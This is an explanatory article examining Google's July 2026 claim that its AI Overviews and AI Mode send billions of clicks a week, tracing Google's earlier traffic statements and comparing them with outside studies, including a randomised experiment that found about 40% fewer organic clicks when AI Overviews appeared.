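# Google's July 2026 claim that AI search sends billions of clicks a week, and the missing data behind it

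## How clicks from Google's AI answers are counted

On 17 July 2026, Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president of knowledge and information, posted publicly that the AI features in Google Search send billions of clicks to websites every week. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, objected in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that Google had published neither the data nor a method, so nobody outside the company could check the figure. The figure matters financially because Google writes its AI answers from the pages of websites, many of which rely on visitors from Google for income.

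### Where the links sit

"AI features in Search" is Google's collective name for AI Overviews, AI Mode and a few similar functions. The marketing news site PPC Land describes an AI Overview as an AI-written summary with links that appears at or near the top of some ordinary results pages. Someone who searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" may read a few paragraphs about herbicides and mowing before reaching the usual list of results. Google's systems decide which searches get a summary. Users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

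AI Mode is Google's conversational search. AI writes the whole response, again with links, and the user can ask follow-up questions. It began as an opt-in experiment, described in Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Users can now go straight from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation, according to Google's user help. AI Mode is still a small part of Search. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) put it at 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic.

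Both features find their links through Google's ordinary search index. Barry Schwartz, who edits the news site Search Engine Roundtable, quotes Google's account of the process at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). For an AI Overview, Google's systems first take the ranked results for the query, check that they are relevant and pass snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For the lawn question, Google's guide for site owners gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as examples. The model then writes a response from the pages it found and links to those that support it. A page about herbicides can therefore be linked in an answer to a question about weeds.

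Some of these links are small icons in the text. Others sit in grouped source cards or in carousels that users must expand. Google rearranged them more than once during 2026. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more links directly beside the relevant text, suggestions for further reading at the end of many responses, and website previews when desktop users hover over a link. *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) reported that in October Google added inline links higher up in the response and a more prominent "Dive Deeper" section with thumbnail images. Such changes can raise the number of clicks even if people's searches stay the same, which makes it hard to compare AI click counts from different months.

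When the user clicks one of the links, the browser opens that page on the website. Until then, the website has had no visit from the user, no matter how much of its information they have already read on Google.

### Impressions, clicks and searches without a click

An impression is one display of a site's link to a user. An organic click is a click from Google to a website through an unpaid link rather than an ad. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. A zero-click search ends without a click to a website, though studies differ on the exact definition.

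Suppose 1,000 people search for help with a weedy lawn, and each sees an AI Overview with a link to the same lawn-care site. The site has 1,000 AI impressions. Twenty people click the link, so its click-through rate (CTR) is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. Another 80 click the site's ordinary result further down the page, and 200 go to other websites. The remaining 700 read Google's page without clicking anything, so 70% of these searches are zero-click searches.

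People can find what they wanted from a search without clicking on anything. Liz Reid, Google's vice president and head of Search, conceded in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that someone who asks when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the first response and go no further. She added that this was already true of older answer features such as sports scores.

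Google explains how it counts clicks in a help page, *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, and warns that the rules may change. A click counts only if it takes the user out of Google, so clicking a link that starts another Google search doesn't count. If a user opens a page, returns to the results and clicks the same link again, that counts as one click. Clicks on two different links count as two, even when one person makes both, so the number of clicks can be higher than the number of readers.

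Google normally counts an impression for an ordinary result as soon as it is on the current page of results, whether or not the user scrolls down to it. It counts one for a link in an AI Overview only when the user scrolls or expands the link into view. Search Engine Journal suggested this may explain why some site owners see their site in live AI answers more often than they would expect from the recorded impressions.

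The rule also affects the click-through rate (CTR). Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 lawn searchers see a link, and 20 of them click it. If the link is an ordinary result near the bottom of the page, it has 1,000 impressions and a CTR of 2%. If it is inside an AI Overview that users must expand, it has 400 impressions and a CTR of 5%. The CTRs of AI features and of Search as a whole therefore have somewhat different denominators, which at least in this respect makes the AI features look better.

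Google treats each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query. If a user asks four questions in a row and the lawn-care site appears in all four responses, the site can get four impressions from one person. If that person clicks only once, after the last question, a researcher could correctly report three zero-click searches and one with a click by counting each question as a search, or no zero-click searches by counting the whole conversation as one.

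These rules apply to the figures that Google gives site owners. Fox published no method, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the billions of clicks a week he claimed were counted by the same rules.

### What a site owner can see

Site owners can see how their pages perform in Google Search with Search Console, a free Google tool. Its main performance report gives clicks, impressions, click-through rate and average position (roughly, how high the site's links appeared on the results page). Owners can break these figures down by page, country and device.

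Google included clicks from AI features in these totals well before it reported them separately. When Google added AI Mode data to the report, site owners couldn't filter it out, as Search Engine Roundtable noted in *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*. The owner of the lawn-care site would have seen 100 clicks from Search, without learning that 20 came from the AI Overview. Google released a separate report for AI features in June 2026, but it showed only impressions until Google added clicks on 1 December 2026.

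Only a site's owners and the users they authorise can see its data in Search Console. Google verifies ownership of each site by looking for a token. Google's *Verify your site ownership* explains that the company periodically checks that the token is still there, and that permissions expire after a grace period if it cannot confirm this. O'Reilly's *Using Google Search Console for Audience Insights* calls the restriction sensible, since the information is for site owners and not the general public. Owners have good reason to want it, because the figures would show competitors which pages bring in readers and from which countries.

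Because each site's report is private, only Google can add up the clicks across all sites. The lawn-care site can check its own 20 clicks but not a rival's. To check a worldwide total, an outsider would need reports from every website Google links to, or from a representative sample. Even that would not have worked in July 2026, because the AI reports for site owners did not include click counts.

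### Why publishers need the visit

A publisher that sells advertising earns money when a reader opens its page and the ads load. If the reader gets the substance of an article from an AI Overview and does not open the page, the publisher has paid for the reporting but shown no ads. Its name may have appeared beside a link, which has some value, but its advertisers do not pay for that.

Subscriptions depend on visits more gradually. People usually read a publication for a while before they pay for it, and they see the offer to subscribe on its own pages. Google encourages site owners to work on their presence in AI features and suggests that visitors from those features may be more inclined to subscribe or buy something. Subscribers who stop visiting also have little reason to renew. In May 2026, Google added a "Subscribed" label to links to publications the user already pays for. Budaraju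 reported that people in early tests were significantly more likely to click links with that label, but she gave no figure.

Websites have long let Google copy and index their pages in exchange for readers. Reid calls this Search's "value exchange with the web" and says it remains strong. Others doubt that, and according to PPC Land, the dispute now centres on whether websites can still survive on visitors from Search when AI Overviews summarise their pages.

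### Number, rate, share and effect

People on both sides of that dispute cite click figures, which often measure different things. The lawn-care site example helps distinguish them.

The link got 20 AI clicks from 1,000 AI impressions, a rate of 2%. The number of clicks and the rate can move in opposite directions. If Google shows the link 3,000 times the following week and 45 people click it, the number more than doubles while the rate falls to 1.5%. A company that is putting AI answers on more searches can therefore truthfully report a growing number of clicks from them even as each appearance of a link becomes less likely to bring a visitor.

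AI features account for 20 of the site's 100 clicks from Search, or 20%. A rise in that share may mean that AI features are sending more clicks, but it can also come from a fall in ordinary clicks. If clicks on the ordinary result drop from 80 to 30 while AI clicks stay at 20, the AI share doubles to 40% even though the site's total clicks from Search fall by half.

The effect of AI features is the difference between the clicks a site gets and the clicks it would have got without them. Nobody directly observes the second number, called the counterfactual. If 150 of the lawn searchers would have clicked the ordinary result without an AI Overview above it, the site lost 50 visits because of the feature, even though the feature "sent" it 20. If only 90 would have clicked, the site gained 10. Search Console would show the same 20 AI clicks and 80 ordinary ones in both cases.

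AI Overviews could reduce or increase clicks to websites. A summary that answers the question removes the need to click. But Reid argues that AI Overviews lead people to search more and ask longer questions, and that they put more links on the page, which gives websites more chances to get a click. If she is right, some of the 1,000 lawn searches would not have happened without AI features, and an estimate of the effect has to include them. A study limited to what happens on a given results page would miss those extra searches. A comparison of total traffic before and after the launch would include them, but it would also include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

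The new click reports still cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced, Wilson-Beales (2026) warns in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, an analysis for publishers. He gives the example of a publisher that is thinking of withdrawing its pages from Google's AI features. Its AI clicks show how much traffic it would put at risk, but its actual loss could be smaller, because some of those readers might arrive through ordinary results instead, and the publisher might also win back others who now stop at the summary.

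Fox's figure of billions of clicks a week is a total for all websites. In August 2025, Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Search, including both AI and ordinary clicks, had stayed "relatively stable" over the year. Publishers say that AI answers have caused them to lose readers. All three claims could be true, since total clicks can hold steady in a year when they would otherwise have grown, and individual sites can lose many clicks even when the total is steady.

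## What Google said about clicks to websites before July 2026

Google was already claiming to send websites "billions of clicks" a day in 2021, three years before it launched AI Overviews. Its executives have repeated the phrase ever since. At first they also said traffic to websites was growing. In 2025 they said it was stable and the clicks were getting better, and by 2026 most of their announcements were about links.

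### Growth every year

In March 2021 Google published a reply to Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro, who had estimated that about 65% of Google searches were zero-click. According to Search Engine Journal, Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, wrote the reply. He called Fishkin's method flawed and said that Search sent billions of clicks to websites every day and that its traffic to the open web had increased every year since Google began.

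Sullivan said that a mobile results page now had 26 links to websites on average, compared with the ten that results pages once showed. He also said that local results, such as restaurant listings, led to more than 2 billion website visits a month. That is about 67 million a day, a small part of "billions". He gave no daily total, growth rate or zero-click percentage.

Most of his post explained why people might reasonably search without clicking. Someone who searches for "sneakers" may realise that they want black ones and search again, so the first search ends without a click even if the second leads to a shop. Others want a currency conversion, or phone a restaurant from the results page. These are good reasons not to treat every zero-click search as a lost visit, but they don't show that Fishkin's 65% was wrong. Search Engine Roundtable's *Rand Updates Metrics On Zero Click Study; Google,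 It's Now Your Turn* (2021) asked Google to confirm or correct the percentage and to show how it varied by type of query.

"Billions" is also imprecise. It would have stayed accurate if Google's daily clicks had fallen from 9 billion to 3 billion. Google's claim that clicks grew every year was more informative, but Google later weakened it.

### Links that "get more clicks"

Google began rolling out AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. In the launch post, *Generative AI in Search*, Reid wrote that links in an AI Overview got "more clicks than if the page had appeared as a traditional web listing" for the same query. Hema Budaraju, then a senior director of product for the feature, told the trade publication Search Engine Land that these links had a higher click-through rate than normal results (*Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*). Google's chief executive,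 Sundar Pichai, made the same claim (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google's Sundar Pichai On AI Overviews Killing Web, Smaller Publishers*), and none of the three gave a number.

The claim compares two positions for the same link and leaves out the rest of the results page. A link that moves from eighth place to the top will probably get more clicks whether or not AI wrote the text around it. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews, clicks and traffic impact* explains that an AI Overview also has fewer prominent links than a list of ten results, which by itself raises the click-through rate of each.

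Suppose 1,000 searches without an AI Overview produce 400 clicks, and the page in eighth place gets 10 of them. With an AI Overview, the same page is one of three linked sources and gets 20 clicks, but the 1,000 searches produce only 300. Reid's sentence would be true of that page, even though websites as a group would have lost a quarter of their clicks.

According to Search Engine Roundtable, when CNBC asked Pichai whether AI Overviews led to more clicks or fewer, he answered that Google had "been able to grow traffic to the ecosystem" year on year. He was speaking in the week AI Overviews launched in the US, so nearly all of that year came before the launch. His answer couldn't show how AI Overviews would affect clicks once everyone had them.

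### Better clicks

In 2025 Google's executives put more weight on what people did after they clicked. Reid told the Financial Times that clicks were "of higher quality" because fewer people opened a page, realised it wasn't what they wanted and left. She said people spent more time on the sites they visited. Search Engine Land's *Google Search boss*, which reported the interview, found no evidence for the claim.

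In May 2025, reporters at Google Marketing Live, the company's advertising event, asked about falling clicks. An executive replied that people now refined their questions before choosing a website, so each visit was "a more highly qualified click". The executive added that Google hoped to see visitors spend more time on sites, but said "we don't have any data to share on this". This was more cautious than Reid's answer on the same point. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Search Delivers ‘Quality Clicks’ Despite Traffic Loss* noted that publishers had no way to check the claim.

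Nick Fox, who would announce the weekly AI figure a year later, criticised the outside research on the podcast AI Inside on 21 May 2025. He said, in remarks quoted by PPC Land, that some studies attributed losses to AI Overviews that came before the feature had launched. That is a sound objection to such studies, but it doesn't apply to the one by the search-data company Ahrefs, which compared click-through rates from March 2024, before the US launch, with those from March 2025.

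Fox also said that "the web is thriving". He cited a 45% increase in the number of unique new pages found by Google's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for its index, between April 2023 and April 2025. This measures how much people publish, which can grow even if readership doesn't. If the same number of clicks were spread over 45% more pages, the average page would get 31% fewer clicks.

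In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that people clicked less often when they saw an AI summary. In *Google Hits Back At Pew Report*, a Google spokesperson told MediaPost, a trade publication for advertisers, that Pew's method was flawed, that its searches were unrepresentative, and that Google had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". Pichai had claimed growth the year before, but Google was now denying a large fall.

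### The August 2025 post

On 6 August 2025 Reid published Google's fullest public account of its traffic to websites. She wrote that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" year over year and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year earlier. A quality click is one after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results. She didn't say how soon a return counts as quick, and she gave no click count or percentage for either claim.

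Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that AI Overviews had launched in the US more than a year before Reid's post. A comparison with the summer of 2024 would therefore be between two periods after the US launch. It would include the effects of AI Mode and of the later expansion of AI Overviews to other countries, but miss much of the US launch's effect. Reid dismissed some outside studies for looking at the wrong period, but her own comparison had a similar problem.

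Her two claims also imply that quick returns fell only slightly. Suppose Google sent 1,000 clicks in each year, and quality clicks rose from 700 to 720. Quick returns would then have fallen from 300 to 280. So if AI Overviews removed many low-value clicks, other low-value clicks must have replaced most of them.

Reid's explanation was that people searched more. Google had said in May that AI Overviews raised usage by over 10% in the US and India for the types of queries that show them. With 10% more of these searches, total clicks from them fall if clicks per search drop by more than about 9%. Clicks elsewhere would then have to grow to keep the overall total steady, and Reid gave no figures for checking whether they did.

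She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic. She wrote that users were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, and that sites offering these were generally gaining. But she didn't say which sites had gained, how much traffic had moved, or whether clicks to YouTube, which Google owns, counted towards the total.

Google's own decisions may have caused part of that shift. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* suggested that Google might be favouring YouTube and its partner Reddit, though Google denied that the partnership explained Reddit's greater visibility. In October Reid told the Wall Street Journal that younger users preferred short videos and forums. According to PPC Land's account of that interview, Google had adjusted its ranking to show more of what people sought out. A publisher that lost readers this way could have lost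 them to changing tastes, the ranking change or both.

Reid wrote that third-party reports "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". She attributed their conclusions to flawed methods, isolated examples and traffic changes from before the AI features, but didn't name a study. Her objection is strongest against reports that generalize from a few sites to the whole web. It is weaker against studies of how often people click on a given results page, because they measure a click rate rather than total traffic.

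### "The open web is already in rapid decline"

A month later, Google's lawyers seemed to contradict this in a federal court in Virginia, where the company was fighting a proposal to force it to sell parts of its advertising business. In a memorandum filed on 5 September 2025, they wrote that "the open web is already in rapid decline" and that a forced sale would speed this up. Search Engine Land's *Google can’t decide if the web is thriving* contrasted the sentence with the executives' public optimism. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, replied on X that the lawyers had meant "open-web display advertising" (banner and similar ads on ordinary websites), not the open web as a whole.

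The wording was broader than that, but the context supports Taylor. The same sentence also mentions publishers that rely on open-web display advertising revenue, and the filing's figures are about ads. According to PPC Land, only 11% of the display ad impressions that advertisers bought through AdWords, Google's ad-buying service, were on the open web in January 2025, down from over 40% in January 2019. The lawyers attributed the decline to advertisers moving spending towards streaming television and retailers' own sites. None of this measures clicks from Search, so the filing is poor evidence against Reid's claim that those clicks were stable.

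### Bounce clicks

In the October interview with the Wall Street Journal, Reid said AI Overviews led to fewer "bounce clicks". She explained the idea further on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in April 2026, in remarks quoted by Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. She said people no longer needed to open a page just to "see the fact, and immediately click back", but those who wanted to read an article for five minutes would still do so.

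Reid used the term both for visits by people who found their fact and left and for visits by people who came straight back to Google "because they weren't happy" with the page. Losing an unhappy visitor may do a publisher little harm. But a visitor who got the right answer in a few seconds had used the publisher's work and may have seen its ads. Such visits could be most of the business for a site that specialises in quick answers.

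On AI Inside in June 2026, Reid added that clicks from AI features tended to have lower bounce rates than the clicks they partly replaced, PPC Land reported. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that publishers keep their longer visits. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways in which 1,000 searches could produce 100 fewer clicks.

| 1,000 searches | Quick returns | Longer visits | All clicks | Share of longer visits |
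|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI Overviews | 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| With them, if only bounce clicks disappear | 100 | 200 | 300 | 67% |
| With them, if both kinds disappear | 140 | 160 | 300 | 53% |

Average click quality rises in both cases. In the second, publishers also lose a fifth of their longer visits, which Reid says doesn't happen. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to show AI Overviews to one randomly chosen group of users, hide them from another, and compare how many visits of each length each group made per person. Counting per person would include visits from any extra searches.

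Publishers can't run this test themselves because their records don't include people who never reached their sites. Google is in a much better position to run it. Pichai said in May 2026 that the company measures sessions, bounce rates and return visits, according to PPC Land. Google had also compared advertising results with and without AI Overviews, and an executive said at the May 2025 event that ads earned "pretty much the same" either way.

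Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* noted that Reid gave no supporting data in her August post or in the two interviews that followed. In one randomised experiment, removing AI Overviews increased organic clicks but didn't change users' satisfaction. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* said this complicated Reid's account, though satisfaction alone doesn't show how long the extra visits lasted.

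### More links, and a doubled click rate

From late 2025, Google's announcements focused on making links more noticeable and appealing. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, published that December, Stein and Zaidi (2025) repeated the claim of billions of clicks a day and promised more links within AI Mode responses.

Budaraju's five changes of May 2026 went further in the same direction. Besides the extra links, website previews and subscription labels, AI responses would now quote forums and social media, with the name of the creator or community beside the link. She said Google was adding the previews because people might hesitate to click when they didn't know where a link led. But she published no click totals for AI features as a whole or for the new links. Search Engine Journal pointed out that someone who gets enough from a quoted post has less reason to open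 the forum discussion it came from.

Google did report one specific gain in clicks, for Preferred Sources. This feature lets users choose sites to see more often in Top Stories, the block of news articles on some results pages. Stein and Zaidi wrote that when users pick a site, they click to it "twice as much on average". In April 2026, Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) said instead that readers were "twice as likely" to click through to a site after marking it.

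The two versions could describe different results. Marking a site makes it appear more often, so a reader might click on it twice as much simply because they see it twice as much, with no change in the click-through rate. If readers are instead twice as likely to click each time they see the site, the rate has doubled, but Google didn't say from what level. It could have risen from 1% to 2%, or from 10% to 20%. People may also mark a site when they are becoming more interested in it, and would have clicked more anyway.

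Google extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* repeated that people were twice as likely to click, and said they had selected more than 345,000 different sources. Because the feature had not reached AI responses until that day, the doubling must have come mainly from earlier use in Top Stories, and did not show how often people clicked links in AI answers.

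A month later Reid told AI Inside that her team was still working out which further measurements would be useful to publishers. When Fox published his weekly figure on 17 July, Search Engine Journal looked through Google's earlier blog posts and executives' statements for a click count specific to AI features and found none.

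## What outside researchers had measured by July 2026

Without a count from Google, outside researchers measured what volunteers did on results pages and how often people clicked through to websites whose owners shared their data. By July 2026, nearly all of their studies had found that people click less often when an AI Overview appears, but the estimates ranged widely. The best estimate comes from a randomised experiment, in which AI Overviews cut organic clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared.

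### Watching people search

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They belonged to a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits from postal addresses, which makes it more representative than a group of people who sign themselves up. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, counted 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

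People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the AI Overview on only about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Fortune (2025) reported that 8% of users had clicked, but the figure is a share of visits, so the share of users who clicked at least once could be higher.

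Pew's software logged the address of each page people visited but not what the results page looked like, so the researchers reran the same searches on 10 and 11 April and saved the results. They counted an AI click if the next page a person had visited matched one of the first three links in the AI Overview, and an ordinary click if it matched another link on the first page of results.

This method misses some clicks. If a link had dropped off the results page by April, a March click on it went into a separate category for people who left Google for another site. A click on the fourth source in an expanded AI Overview did not count as an AI click either, so the true figure may be somewhat above 1%. The 1% figure is also based on only about 120 to 160 clicks. For some searches, Google may have shown an AI Overview in March but not in April, or the reverse. Random errors of that kind make the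 two groups of pages look more alike, so they would tend to hide part of the gap between 8% and 15%.

A more serious problem is that Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview. It shows them more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues used a regression model to compare searches of similar length and form, allowing for differences in how often people click. For short queries that weren't questions, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap was smaller for longer queries. But the model could not account for whether someone wanted a single fact or a long article, and the researchers made no causal claim.

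Google objected that Pew's searches were unrepresentative but did not explain how in the statement PPC Land quoted. Pew used whatever the panel members searched for that month, which is a fairer sample than a marketer's list of keywords, though it covers only one country. Search Engine Journal argued that the sample was too small. That is a reasonable worry about the 1% figure, but a gap between 8% and 15% across 91,121 visits is far too large to be chance.

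Aaron Smith, one of the Pew researchers, told the BBC that Pew's findings were "broadly consistent with independent studies conducted by web analytics firms", according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. Those firms have far more data than Pew, but they sell services to people worried about their search traffic.

### Click rates before and after

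Ahrefs, which sells software to search marketers, published the most widely quoted of these estimates. In April 2025 it reported that AI Overviews lowered the click-through rate of the top-ranking page by 34.5%. In February 2026, using data from December 2025, it raised the figure to 58%. Each study covered 150,000 keywords that triggered an AI Overview and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. The click-through rates came from Search Console and covered only desktop searches.

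To allow for other changes over the period, Ahrefs used the keywords without AI Overviews to estimate what would have happened to the others. Law, in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, gives the figures:

| Top-ranking page, desktop CTR | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% |
| Keywords with an AI Overview by 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% |

The CTR for keywords without AI Overviews fell from 7.57% to 3.89%, about 51% of its earlier level. If the CTR for keywords with AI Overviews had fallen in the same proportion, it would have dropped from 7.26% to 3.73%. It actually dropped to 1.57%, which is 58% below 3.73%.

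Law's figures show that the top page had lost 78 of every 100 clicks compared with 2023. His 58% is the shortfall from an expected rate that had itself fallen by half, so it doesn't support his statement that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could "historically" earn.

In the first study, the top page's CTR fell from 7.3% to 2.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google’s AI Overviews are quietly draining clicks from top sites*. That was 34.5% below the rate Ahrefs had expected, which implies an expected rate of about 4.0%. The expected rate was nearly the same in the second study, so most of the increase in the shortfall, from 34.5% to 58%, came from the drop in the actual rate from 2.6% to 1.6%. If the two sets of keywords are comparable, people had become less likely to click the top result below an AI Overview.

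The calculation depends on the assumption that, without AI Overviews, CTR would have fallen by the same proportion for both groups of keywords. That is hard to defend because the comparison group lost half its CTR for other reasons. If those reasons affected easily answered questions more than other searches, Ahrefs would have attributed the difference to AI Overviews. More ads could be one such reason. Solis used Similarweb data to examine searches for headphones, jeans, online games and greeting cards, and argued that text ads and other features of the results page may have taken more clicks than AI Overviews.

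The 58% also applies only to the top-ranked page. Ahrefs found smaller shortfalls for lower results, from 51% for the second to 19% for the tenth. If a reader skips the top result and clicks another site's link in the AI Overview, the top page loses a visit but websites as a group do not.

Google's complaint that outside reports rely on isolated examples doesn't apply to a study of 300,000 keywords, but it applies better to the work of Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that studied its own clients.

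In November 2025 Seer Interactive reported on 3,119 informational search terms for which 42 of its clients ranked. For terms with an AI Overview, the average organic click-through rate (CTR) fell from 1.76% in June 2024 to 0.61% in September 2025. Seer called this a 61% decline, though the drop between its two figures is 65%. For terms without an AI Overview, the CTR fell from 2.74% to 1.62%.

Seer sorted the terms by whether they had an AI Overview in September 2025 and then followed both groups back in time. The terms with AI Overviews had the lower CTR in every month. The agency concluded that Google was adding AI Overviews to searches that had always produced fewer clicks. So part of the gap between 8% and 15% in Pew's data probably predates AI Overviews.

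Applying Ahrefs' adjustment to Seer's numbers gives a much smaller effect than the headline figure. If the terms with AI Overviews had declined in the same proportion as the others, their CTR would have been about 1.04% in September 2025. The actual CTR was 0.61%, which is 41% lower. This estimate is approximate because some of the terms may already have had AI Overviews in June 2024, just after the US launch.

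Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), published in April, reports that the click-through rate (CTR) on searches with AI Overviews fell from 3.19% in January 2025 to 1.31% in December, then rose to 2.36% by February 2026, although Seer had expected the decline to continue. The CTR on searches without AI Overviews also rose over those last two months, from 3.16% to 3.82%, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole recovery. Two months are too few to rule out a seasonal effect.

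The update covers 53 brands and 5.47 million queries of all kinds, and it does not continue the earlier series. Its CTR for September 2025 is 2.14%, more than three times the first study's 0.61%, solely because the two studies chose different queries.

Seer's study also shows that the click-through rate (CTR) can fall without a fall in clicks. Between September and October 2025, impressions for informational searches where the AI Overview linked to the client's site rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million. Clicks barely changed, at about 400,000 a month, so the CTR fell from 2.52% to 1.21%.

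Semrush, another marketing software company, found a small change in the opposite direction. It compared the same keywords before and after they gained an AI Overview, and the share of zero-click searches fell from 38.1% to 36.2%, according to Whole Whale's *Google’s Gaslighting*. That result deserves some weight, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### Hiding AI Overviews at random

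Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems by randomly choosing who saw AI Overviews. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and had them install a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and have a recent history of ordinary browsing. PPC Land reported that 1,065 of the 3,710 people who started the screening entered the main study. The researchers removed 19 people who worked as search-quality raters for Google, because their searches were unlikely to be typical.

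The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The researchers observed each person for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

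Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except whether they see AI Overviews. People in both groups have similar interests and ask similar questions. They also search during the same weeks, so a change in Google's ads or the growing use of chatbots affects both groups equally. The extension recorded when Google tried to show an AI Overview, even when the extension hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. The group with hidden AI Overviews therefore provides the missing evidence of what people would have done without them.

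Google tried to show an AI Overview on about 41% of the 68,089 searches in these two groups. On those searches, people made 62 organic clicks per 100 searches when the extension hid the AI Overview and 37 when they saw it. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. The share of searches without an organic click rose from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. The researchers counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including links in the AI Overview, so the 39.8% is a net loss for websites as a group.

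Two checks support the result. On searches where Google had no AI Overview, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate. The researchers also swapped the groups after two weeks. People who started seeing AI Overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

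The loss was concentrated in informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or searches by people who wanted to buy something, though they had fewer of those. The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, and those further down made no measurable difference. Moving AI Overviews down might not restore the clicks, however, because Google chose the positions and may put them lower on searches where people would ignore them anyway.

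#### Did people search more?

Agarwal and Sen also checked whether AI Overviews lead people to search more, as Google argues. They found no significant difference, but their estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out Google's claim. In their April draft, people who saw AI Overviews made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, five more than people who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, but it is also close to the increase Google claims, since 10% more searches of the kinds that show AI Overviews would add about four per person.

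Even if the extra searches were real, they made up for only a small part of the lost clicks. Counting all searches, the draft's averages give about 51 organic clicks per person with AI Overviews and 60 without, a drop of about 15%, compared with 19% per search. Both drops are much smaller than 39.8% because most searches had no AI Overview. The 15% figure is more relevant to a publisher who wants to know how AI Overviews affect total traffic from Google, though it comes from a few hundred people.

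The experiment also left out phones, where SparkToro estimates that two-thirds of searches take place. People who take paid surveys may search differently from everyone else, so Google could fairly repeat its objection about unrepresentative queries. It could not say the researchers compared the wrong periods, because both groups searched at the same time. The data also predate Google's May 2026 changes to AI links, which may have recovered some clicks.

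Two weeks may be too short for people's habits to change fully. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said the effect could shrink if people learned to scroll past AI Overviews, or grow if Google moved towards AI Mode.

The AI Mode group made 36 organic clicks per 100 searches, against 53 in the group that used Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which should have raised that group's click rate. But many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The extension also forced them to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a particular website, whereas ordinary users can choose. The result gives some reason to expect fewer clicks from AI Mode, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the size of the drop.

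#### Were the lost clicks bounce clicks?

The experiment can test Google's claim that AI Overviews mainly remove bounce clicks, because the group without AI Overviews still made the clicks that the summaries would have prevented. If most of those were bounce clicks, that group's visits should have been noticeably worse than the other group's.

Search Engine Journal reported that in both groups, people returned to the results page after about 4 in 10 of the clicks that opened in the same tab, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the page didn't differ measurably between the groups either.

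If Google's explanation were right, hiding AI Overviews should have noticeably raised the share of visits lasting under ten seconds. Hiding them added 25 clicks per 100 searches to the existing 37. If all 25 had led to visits that short, such visits would have made up about half of the total instead of 18%. If only half of them had, the share would have risen to about 31%.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI Overviews mostly remove bounce clicks, at least on desktop. It doesn't rule out a modest difference in quality, or one that these measures miss. For example, the ten-second test would not count it as a bounce if someone spent 20 seconds finding a fact and left satisfied. Sen told Seufert that Google might be using another measure or looking at particular groups of users, and that the researchers couldn't see whether people went on to buy anything.

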